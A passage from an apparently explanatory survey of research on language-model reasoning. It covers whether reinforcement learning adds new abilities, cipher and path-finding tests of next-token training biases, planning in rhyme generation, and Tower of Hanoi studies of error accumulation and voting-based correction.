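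On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, where the base model soon found valid solutions. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the trained model showed no improvement.

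The result depends on a fallible judge and one pair of models, although Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand. They also prove that GRPO favours correct reasoning on average, even though the reward ignores it. Let $p$ be the share of responses with correct reasoning, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the chances that correct and incorrect reasoning lead to the right answer. In a large group of responses, the expected advantage of one with correct reasoning approaches

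$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, this comes to about 1.46, compared with −0.36 for a response with incorrect reasoning.

The proof doesn't settle whether the reasoning is new. It assumes that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$ and that some responses in the group are correct. Yue and colleagues could accept those assumptions and the result, which is that correct reasoning the model already samples becomes more common. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, many responses still contained flawed reasoning after 180 steps, even on questions that the model almost always answered correctly.

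### When to take which step

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make base models reason without retraining them. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to a middle layer of the base model to make that kind of step more likely.

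The base model then solved problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. When the two predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's hidden state determined which vector to add. Otherwise, the base model continued unchanged. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for models built on Qwen2.5.

| Reasoning model | How developers trained it | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed |
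|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 82.7% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Imitation of R1 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% |
| QwQ 32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained only by reinforcement learning and 11% for models trained to imitate another model. Steering affected only about 5–12% of the tokens in the first group. Steering with random vectors made the base model worse, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly taught these models when to use steps that the base model could already take.

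Even if that conclusion is right, the model still learns a good deal from reinforcement learning. The trained model chose when and how to steer the base model, so the base model didn't reason this well by itself. On the two harder benchmarks, steering closed only about half to three-fifths of the gap for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, and the rest may involve changes that a few vectors can't reproduce. For the imitation-trained models, Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable vectors.

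*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a related result for backtracking. The base model and the reasoning model had similar internal directions associated with it, but adding either direction made only the reasoning model backtrack.

If training only had to bring out what the model already tends to do, making its likely responses even more likely should work nearly as well as rewarding correct ones. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the first method, called sharpening, with the second on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. Sharpening alone gave limited gains in mathematics and tended to be unstable, while rewarding correct answers could produce much larger and steadier gains. Correct solutions may already be among a model's possible responses, but the model doesn't always favour them, and the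 reward adds information about which responses are correct.

### Problems with no success to reward

When all 16 answers in a group are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this problem on a task that requires finding a path through a graph. They tried several remedies, including partial rewards and incentives for varied answers, but none worked if the base model never found a correct path. When they added easier graphs to the training set, a model trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning eventually solved the hard graphs too. The skill must have carried over from the easier graphs, since the model started with no successes on the hard ones.

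Partial credit can sometimes help a model begin to learn a task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes coding tasks on which a model almost never passed every test. Rewarding only complete success failed. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. Starting with partial credit and then rewarding only complete success worked, though the success rate first stayed below 1% for about 450 steps. Anyone who stopped training during that period would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task.

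Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models more direct help. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model could barely solve or couldn't solve in 256 attempts, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of them. They then continued with GRPO. Across five starting models, this method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions brought in outside information, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning expands a model's range by itself.

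There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems a base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. The model also stopped solving other problems, which hid the gains in the average. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on easier problems could lower it.

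Such counts overstate the gain if chance decides which problems are in them. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so a later success doesn't prove that anything changed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows this effect on eight problems, which were chosen because one of the paper's systems had solved them within 16 attempts and the base model and the trained model hadn't. That system's accuracy on these problems was 9.4%, but fell to 3.6% with 256 samples.

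The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished base model raised its success rate both on single attempts (pass@1) and within 32 attempts (pass@32), whereas another training sequence starting from the same model raised only pass@1. The authors think the model explores more widely when it hasn't already been exposed to correct solutions. However, 32 attempts are too few to show which problems the model couldn't have solved before reinforcement learning.

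### Longer training

Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps on about 460,000 responses, less than a tenth of the number used to train R1-Zero. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, argues for longer training. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. They found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, but also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), the range of solvable problems grew most where the starting model was weak.

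More training steps don't necessarily add anything new, however. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) finds that the weights move in nearly a straight line during reinforcement learning. Extending that line from early training was enough to match the performance of the fully trained models without running the remaining steps. In those runs, later training mostly continued the earlier changes. But a simple change in the weights can still have large effects on long answers, and progress isn't always so steady, as the 450-step delay on the coding tasks shows.

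### Proofs and programs that nobody can guess

Formal proofs and programs with thorough tests largely remove the problem of lucky answers. AuXSpec concerns formal specifications, which are exact, computer-checkable statements of what a program should do. A 27-billion-parameter model first learned the task from examples and then trained with reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the final model solved 96.3% and the version before reinforcement learning solved 85.7%. The final model did better with 8 attempts (88.2%) than the earlier version did with 256. Thirty-three problems were solved only after reinforcement learning, and one only before it.

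That is much harder to explain as a shift in success from some problems to others. But the gap narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the better model had few problems left to solve. The earlier version might therefore come closer with thousands more attempts.

*Reap* (2026) describes a similar gain in theorem proving, where a program accepts only valid proofs. After five rounds of reinforcement learning, the model solved 191 of the 244 problems on a standard test, up from 134. It had eight attempts at each problem, with a search of 8,192 simulations per attempt, so the earlier version had failed despite extensive searching. But this comparison doesn't show how many more problems the earlier version would have solved with further attempts.

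On tasks that take a model many turns, *KARL* (2026) reports that a version of GLM 4.5 Air trained with reinforcement learning did better with its best of two attempts than the original did with its best of 16. Sixteen attempts is a small number for testing whether the original can catch up, because in mathematics the original model often overtakes the trained one only after dozens or hundreds of attempts.

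The trained model doesn't always do better when answers are hard to guess. Yue and colleagues found that the base model also had the advantage on coding benchmarks, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. Wen and colleagues, however, cite another model, AceReason-Nemotron, which kept its lead on LiveCodeBench v6, a later coding benchmark. The evidence so far suggests that some training runs make new problems solvable in a realistic number of attempts and others don't, depending on the problems, the algorithm and the starting model.

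### One success in a million

The claim that a solution is "already in the base model" means little without a limit on the number of attempts. The formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities never gives a token zero probability, so any text has some chance of appearing, including a proof that nobody has found. Even a program that picked tokens at random from OLMo 2's vocabulary would produce a given 100-token proof about once in $10^{500}$ attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claim on 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

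Suppose a solution takes 20 decisions in a row, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. If the decisions are independent, its chance of getting them all right is

$$0.5^{20}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

With 256 attempts, the base model would find the solution about 0.02% of the time. If training raises the chance of making each decision correctly to 95%, the model will succeed in 36% of single attempts. The base model could already make each decision correctly, as Venhoff and colleagues' experiments suggest for real reasoning steps, but in practice it couldn't solve the problem.

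If reinforcement learning began with the full problem, the model would almost never find this solution, since only about one in 65,000 groups of 16 responses would contain a success. On a problem that needs only five of the decisions, about 40% of groups would contain one. Training on such problems can make the individual decisions more reliable, until the model solves the longer problem often enough to learn from it. The easier graphs in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment may have helped in the same way.

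The number of attempts also matters to anyone using the base model instead. A million attempts at 1,000 tokens each would take a billion tokens, and someone would still have to identify the correct one. A proof checker can do that automatically, but if nobody knows how to check the answers to a question, even a pass@256 of 99% leaves the user with 256 answers and no way to tell which are right.

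## Shift ciphers and path-finding: where next-token training still shows

Reasoning models begin their training by predicting existing text. If this affects what they can do, some of their mistakes should be predictable from this training alone, even on tasks that have little to do with continuing a text. Researchers have tested this with simple ciphers and with a path-finding puzzle that has an easy solution.

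### Decoding a cipher

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With the letters numbered from 0 for a to 25 for z, a shift of $k$ turns letter $p$ into

$$c=(p+k)\bmod 26$$

The most common version, rot-13, uses a shift of 13. Counting from a = 0, the letter s is number 18, and 18 + 13 − 26 is 5, which is f. Likewise, t becomes g, a becomes n and y becomes l, so "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding moves each letter back 13 places. The same rule works equally well for any shift and any message.

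McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that language models would still decode some messages better than others, depending on how probable the answer is as ordinary text. They based this on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate message fits the coded text, and the second measures how likely the message is in general. Only one message fits the coded text, so the second factor wouldn't matter if a network estimated the fit perfectly. But its estimate is imperfect, so several candidates remain plausible.

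One test sentence ends with "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose that, by a model's estimates, the coded word fits "owl" 20 times better than "own", but "own" is 1,000 times more likely after "their". The model will then favour "own" by 50 to 1. GPT-4 did answer "own".

For the main test, McCoy and colleagues took sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less probable. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse the order of a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time if it was improbable.

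Accuracy also depended on how often people write about a task. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. A shift of 2 is no harder, but it is rare in web text, whereas 1 is the obvious example and Julius Caesar used 3. GPT-4 correctly sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse order. With numbers, where both directions are about equally common in text, it scored 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards isn't difficult in itself.

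McCoy and colleagues asked models for direct answers and claimed only that some versions of the tasks are harder than others, so their results don't show that language models can't do them. The bias can be useful, for example when a model corrects a typing error. It depends on the text the model learned from and on the model's imperfect grasp of the task, and it doesn't follow from next-token prediction alone. A next-token predictor trained on random letters wouldn't learn to prefer "own" to "owl".

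### What remained in o1

A year later, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, the same group (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It decoded 92% of messages in the most probable group and 47% in the least probable. Both figures are far above GPT-4's, but the gap between them, 45 percentage points, is no smaller than GPT-4's gap of 38.

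The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On five tasks, o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions. But some scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to sort began with "i", o1 sorted them better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a probable sentence, but did worse with 12 when the sentence was less probable.

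OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported its length, so the researchers could use length as well as accuracy to measure difficulty. On all four tasks that tested the effect of answer probability, o1 tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, although its accuracy was nearly the same (99.9% and 100%). Accuracy alone would not have shown that difference, because o1 made up for the unfamiliar task by reasoning for longer.

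McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect persists. The model writes its chain of thought with the same preference for probable text, and it may rate probable answers as more plausible when comparing options. They propose giving these tasks to a component that doesn't rely on probabilities, such as one that runs Python code. A program for a shift of 12 differs from one for 13 by a single number, and it decodes "owl" and "own" equally well.

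A search found no repeats of these tests on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026, so the o1 figures don't establish whether the effect persists in current models or how large it is.

### A path with one hard choice

"Next-token prediction" can refer to how a model learns or how it writes. When a model writes, it reads back its own tokens. During pretraining, it reads the correct text up to each point, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that critics often confuse the two, and that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token well.

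They designed a puzzle to show this. Several arms lead out from a central point, and the model has to find the path from the centre to the end of one of them. Here is a small example with two arms:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8

The prompt lists the six links in random order, followed by the start (7) and the goal (4). The correct answer is 7, 2, 9, 4.

The only hard part is choosing between 2 and 5. The easiest way is to work backwards from 4, since only 9 leads to 4, only 2 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 2. But teacher forcing lets the model learn to predict most of the path without learning to work backwards. When it learns to predict the 9, its input already contains the correct 2, so it only has to find the link that starts with 2. It can then find the 4 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding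 to its trainer's cues.

Once a model has learned the lookup, predicting the later nodes no longer trains it to work backwards. It has to learn the whole method from the first choice alone. If the method takes $l$ steps and the model has $c$ candidate operations for each, there are $c^l$ combinations to search, or 1,024 with four candidates and five steps. A combination with one wrong step predicts the first node no better than a completely wrong one, so the model gets no signal that it is close. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem when every sampled answer fails.

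Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network that carries a running state through the text, on 200,000 puzzles of each shape. They tested the models on new puzzles of the same shape. The table shows accuracy on puzzles with five arms of four nodes each, where guessing an arm at random gives 20%.

| Model | Ordinary training | Path written in reverse | Several tokens predicted at once |
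|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini, from random weights | 19.1% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2 Large, already pretrained | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Mamba, from random weights | 20.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |

With ordinary training, the models had learned only the lookup. Given a random first node, they followed that arm to its end at least 99.5% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node didn't help (18.9%), so having to learn the rest of the path wasn't what made the first node hard to predict. The models went wrong at the first step, so the failure didn't come from small errors adding up over a long answer.

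The results on reversed paths show that neither the architecture nor token-by-token generation caused the failure. These models were still trained by teacher forcing and wrote one token at a time. But when the path starts from the goal, each node can be looked up from the previous one, so the shortcut is the correct method.

The last column of the table shows a different remedy. Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct path in the input with identical placeholder tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path $r$ from the puzzle $p$:

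$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\sum_{i}\log P(r_i\mid p,\$,\dots,\$;\theta)$$

With no correct prefix to rely on, GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first and then the earlier ones, as if it were working backwards. But models are hard to train this way. GPT-2 Large scored 0% both with 20 arms and with two arms of length 20. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest puzzle, and Mamba failed on every puzzle.

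An ideal next-token predictor would name the correct first node immediately. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a transformer of this kind can express a solution, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain the failure. Next-token training made the models bad at predicting the first node in this puzzle.

### Working backwards in writing

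A chain of thought could solve the puzzle by listing the path backward from the goal (4, 9, 2, 7) and then reversing it. Each step is easy, and the model no longer has to make the hard choice in a single pass. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe training on such steps as an immediate way around the failure. They see no conflict between this failure and the proofs that written steps help, because their training text omits the steps a model would need before the first node.

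Written reasoning can therefore remove the path-finding failure completely. It helped less in the cipher tests, where o1 was more accurate than GPT-4 but the gap between probable and improbable answers didn't shrink. Even in path-finding, the model still has to learn to write the right steps. In reinforcement learning, it reads its own tokens instead of a correct prefix, so it can't use the lookup to avoid the hard choice, but that alone may not be enough. If it answers directly, a random guess among five arms earns the reward a fifth of the time, and the reward carries no more information about the method than the first node did in ordinary training. A model that had already learned from other texts how to search backwards would have a much better chance, because training could reinforce the attempts in which it did so.

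Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that a model with such experience might solve the puzzle. They didn't test models as large as Llama 2, and they are unsure whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned to write out a search of a graph and then give the path with the lowest total weight. The training searches were all correct and complete, but some were less efficient than others. Models trained on the inefficient searches predicted the next token with more confidence, which suggests that next-token training can favour a roundabout method simply because it is easier to predict.

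### Later work on the training objective

*Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) calls the star puzzle "an extreme case" and notes that other transformer designs can solve it, but predicting more tokens doesn't reliably work. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models with extra outputs for upcoming tokens failed on a puzzle with five arms of length five, but a model that also learned the order of upcoming tokens solved it perfectly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a model trained to predict its own next hidden state succeeded on every shape tested, while three methods that predicted additional tokens did not.

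Another approach keeps teacher forcing but changes the training text. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later stretch of the path into the training examples as a subgoal, so that the model learns to generate such subgoals itself.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to open-ended tasks, where a good answer also has to be new. It compares one of these tasks to the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline first, even though it comes last. In the task, the model learns about a set of parents with several children each, and has to produce two children followed by their shared parent.

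The efficient method is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. Teacher forcing again hides this method from the model, which can easily identify the parent once it has seen both children. The model then has to learn pair by pair which children go together. With $m$ parents and $n$ children each, the number of facts to learn grows with $mn^2$ rather than $mn$. For 10 parents with 20 children each, that is 4,000 facts instead of 200.

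Nagarajan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2B once with ordinary next-token training and once with a mixture that also required it to predict all the tokens at once. They counted the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. The mixture raised this share nearly fivefold on the parent task and on a similar task that required finding three mutually connected points. Both versions wrote their answers one token at a time, so the gain came from the difference in training.

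Ordinary training was inefficient here but didn't fail completely, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more data. Reordering the text doesn't always help. Writing the parent first would make the first task easy, but no order helps with three connected points, because each depends on the other two. The evidence from realistic text is weaker, since on news summaries the larger models trained to predict several tokens at once produced only slightly more varied text, and not consistently.

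The study doesn't test reinforcement learning or chain of thought. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that both are meant to improve a single answer rather than the variety across many answers. They also question whether writing out candidates is an efficient way to search a very large number of them.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

There is also evidence that ordinary language models look ahead within a single forward pass. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

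The model had computed possible endings for the second line before writing any of it, rather than improvising until the last word and only then looking for a rhyme. The researchers found this by building a second network that approximates the model using 30 million features, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. The model's pass at that point output only the next token, but later passes could use the endings it had computed.

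Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model. They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break, so the model was using what it had computed there to choose the rhyme several words later.

They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tools may have missed the features. The method also gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples were selected from those successes.

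Next-token training can encourage this kind of planning. A comment in the LessWrong discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, apparently by one of the researchers, gives the example of the answer "An astronomer". Predicting "An" rather than "A" requires predicting that the word after it begins with a vowel.

The star puzzle also rewards looking ahead, so that reward alone can't explain why models learn to plan in ordinary text but not in the puzzle. The difference may be whether partial progress improves predictions. In ordinary text, even a rough idea of the coming word makes "An" easier to predict, and there are many examples to learn from. In the star puzzle, a model that has traced the path most of the way back from the goal still has to guess the first node.

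## The Tower of Hanoi: whether long reasoning breaks down through accumulated error

Written steps let a model carry out more operations in sequence, but every step is also a chance to make a mistake. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist known for his early work on neural networks, argues that such mistakes must eventually ruin any long answer that a model writes token by token. Let $e$ be the probability that a token leads away from every correct answer. If each token carries this risk independently of the others, and no later token can repair the damage, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

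$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

which falls exponentially as $n$ grows. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), people most often cite the version in LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. In September 2025, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports, he repeated that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed". The argument is about how a model writes, whereas the failure on the star puzzle came from how it learned.

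### Twice as many moves for each disk

The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient test of this argument because adding disks can make the solution as long as needed. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, sits on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move $n$ disks, the player moves the upper $n-1$ to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg and then moves the others onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

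Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time. If the formula counts moves instead of tokens, the chance of solving ten disks is

$$0.999^{1023}\approx0.36$$

For twenty disks, the chance of finishing without an error is less than one in $10^{455}$. To have a 36% chance there too, the model could make only about one error per million moves.

Even a constant error rate per move looks like a sudden breakdown on a graph of success against the number of disks, because each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A model that solves the puzzle 90% of the time at one size would solve it 81% of the time at the next, and then 66%, 43%, 18% and 3%.

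The formula holds only if errors are independent and the model never corrects them. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether models might correct themselves. Clustered errors reduce the success rate less than independent errors with the same average rate. If half of all attempts contain no errors and the other half have an error rate of 0.2% per move, the average is still 0.1%, but the model solves ten disks 56% of the time instead of 36%. An error rate that rises as the text gets longer lowers the success rate.

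Correcting errors can matter far more. If the model with 99.9% accuracy caught and fixed 999 of every 1,000 errors, its chance of solving the puzzle with twenty disks would rise from practically zero to 35%.

### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary. They wrote a simulator for each puzzle to check every move.

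| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move $n$ disks to another peg | $2^n-1$ |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a row with one empty space | $(n+1)^2-1$ |
| River Crossing | Ferry $n$ actors and their $n$ agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacked blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

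"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, models without long reasoning did as well as models with it, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, long reasoning helped. On large puzzles, accuracy dropped to zero with or without it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the accuracy of reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

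The models reasoned more as the puzzle grew, but near the point of collapse they unexpectedly reasoned less, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

No single error rate per move explains these results. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first wrong move at around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 73% of the time, but it solved it nearly every time. With twelve disks it went wrong within 50 moves, although it had got past move 100 with ten. In River Crossing with three pairs, it failed after about four moves.

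The researchers also gave the models an algorithm for two of the puzzles, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same point. They concluded that the models have trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps. The Tower of Hanoi result is stronger evidence for this, because the algorithm determines every move. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm only tries possible moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still has to search.

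### Output limits, impossible crossings and short programs

Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiments rather than the models in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. One objection was that long solutions don't fit within the output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed their results for more than 12 disks.

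But the models failed long before that. A solution for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen considered that models might repeat the complete list of moves at every step of their reasoning, which would use up the limit at six or seven disks. Lawsen revised the reply after commenters pointed out that models don't do this.

The revised version suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. It cites a model that cut a Hanoi solution short to keep the answer from getting too long. This could explain why reasoning got shorter on large puzzles, but not why the moves were wrong. A list can stop early without containing an illegal move, but with eight disks the models first made errors around move 40 or 50 of 255.

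The objection to River Crossing is correct. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so the test counted models as failing on impossible cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases too. But the collapse mostly began at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

Lawsen also questioned whether listing moves is a fair test of reasoning, and asked models to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead. Four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is plausible because the algorithm is well known and takes only a few lines of code.

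The programs show that the models can produce a correct method for solving the puzzle, but the collapse shows that they can't reliably carry it out move by move. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can reason through the steps themselves, without a program. A model that can write and run a program can solve the puzzle with 15 disks, but the list of moves is a better test of how long a model can work without a mistake.

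Lawsen's remaining objection is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while Blocks World offers many possible moves at each step. The original Blocks World prompt also asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one. The revised paper prints a prompt that doesn't ask for the shortest solution.

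### Small slips or unfamiliar problems

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) later reproduced the collapse but explained it differently. It always used ten disks and varied how many of the first moves the model had to give, so the length of the answer changed but the number of disks didn't. It also numbered the disks in random order so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed on long answers, and it followed the curve expected if small random errors build up. The paper takes this as evidence that the collapse isn't a failure of reasoning. The good fit doesn't rule out other causes, but it shows that a collapse alone is weak evidence that a model can't reason.

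Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always writes its most probable token. It collapsed at eight disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Its errors at temperature zero must have come from the tokens it ranked most probable, so "random" here doesn't mean that the program drew an unlucky token.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) suggests that long reasoning might also fail because a problem is unfamiliar. The researchers trained language models from scratch in an artificial environment, then changed the task, length or format of the problems. Written reasoning worked on problems like those in the training data but broke down on different ones, where the researchers call it "a brittle mirage". If large models behave this way, their error rate depends on how familiar the problem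 is, so it isn't constant.

That would help explain why Claude could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. In the cipher tests, GPT-4 did much better with common shifts than with rare ones, which fits the same explanation.

However, the "mirage" experiments can't show where large models reach their limits. A small model trained on only a few artificial tasks has had little chance to learn methods that carry over to new ones. Large models learn from far more varied text, and it is often unclear whether a problem is outside their training distribution.

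### A million moves, one call at a time

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the twenty-disk puzzle without a wrong move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model, inside a system called MAKER.

Each call to the model produces one move. The prompt gives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a strategy for an even number of disks:

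- If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

With two disks on the first peg, for example, the smaller disk goes to the second peg, the larger to the third, and then the smaller to the third. After each move, the model writes the new position. The harness copies the move and the position into the next prompt and leaves out everything earlier, so the context never grows.

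This makes each step easier than in Apple's test, which asked only for a list of moves. Lawsen notes that on large puzzles models usually skip the intermediate positions and go straight to the list. They then have no written record of the current position, which would help in the same way that a running result makes long lists of permutations manageable. The algorithm Apple supplied was also harder to follow, because it breaks the puzzle into nested smaller puzzles that the model must track.

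To correct errors, the harness samples several answers for each move and accepts the first one that is $k$ votes ahead of every other. Let $p$ be the probability that a single answer is correct. If all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case for voting, the probability of getting all $s$ moves right is

$$\left(1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

With $k=1$ this is just $p^s$, LeCun's formula. The table shows what happens with twenty disks as the required lead grows.

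| Lead required ($k$) | Success if each answer is 99% reliable | Success if each answer is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below $10^{-4576}$ | Below $10^{-455}$ |
| 2 | Below $10^{-46}$ | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Over 99.99% |

The chance of success still falls exponentially with the number of moves for any fixed $k$. But $k$ only has to grow logarithmically with the number of moves to keep that chance constant, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per move.

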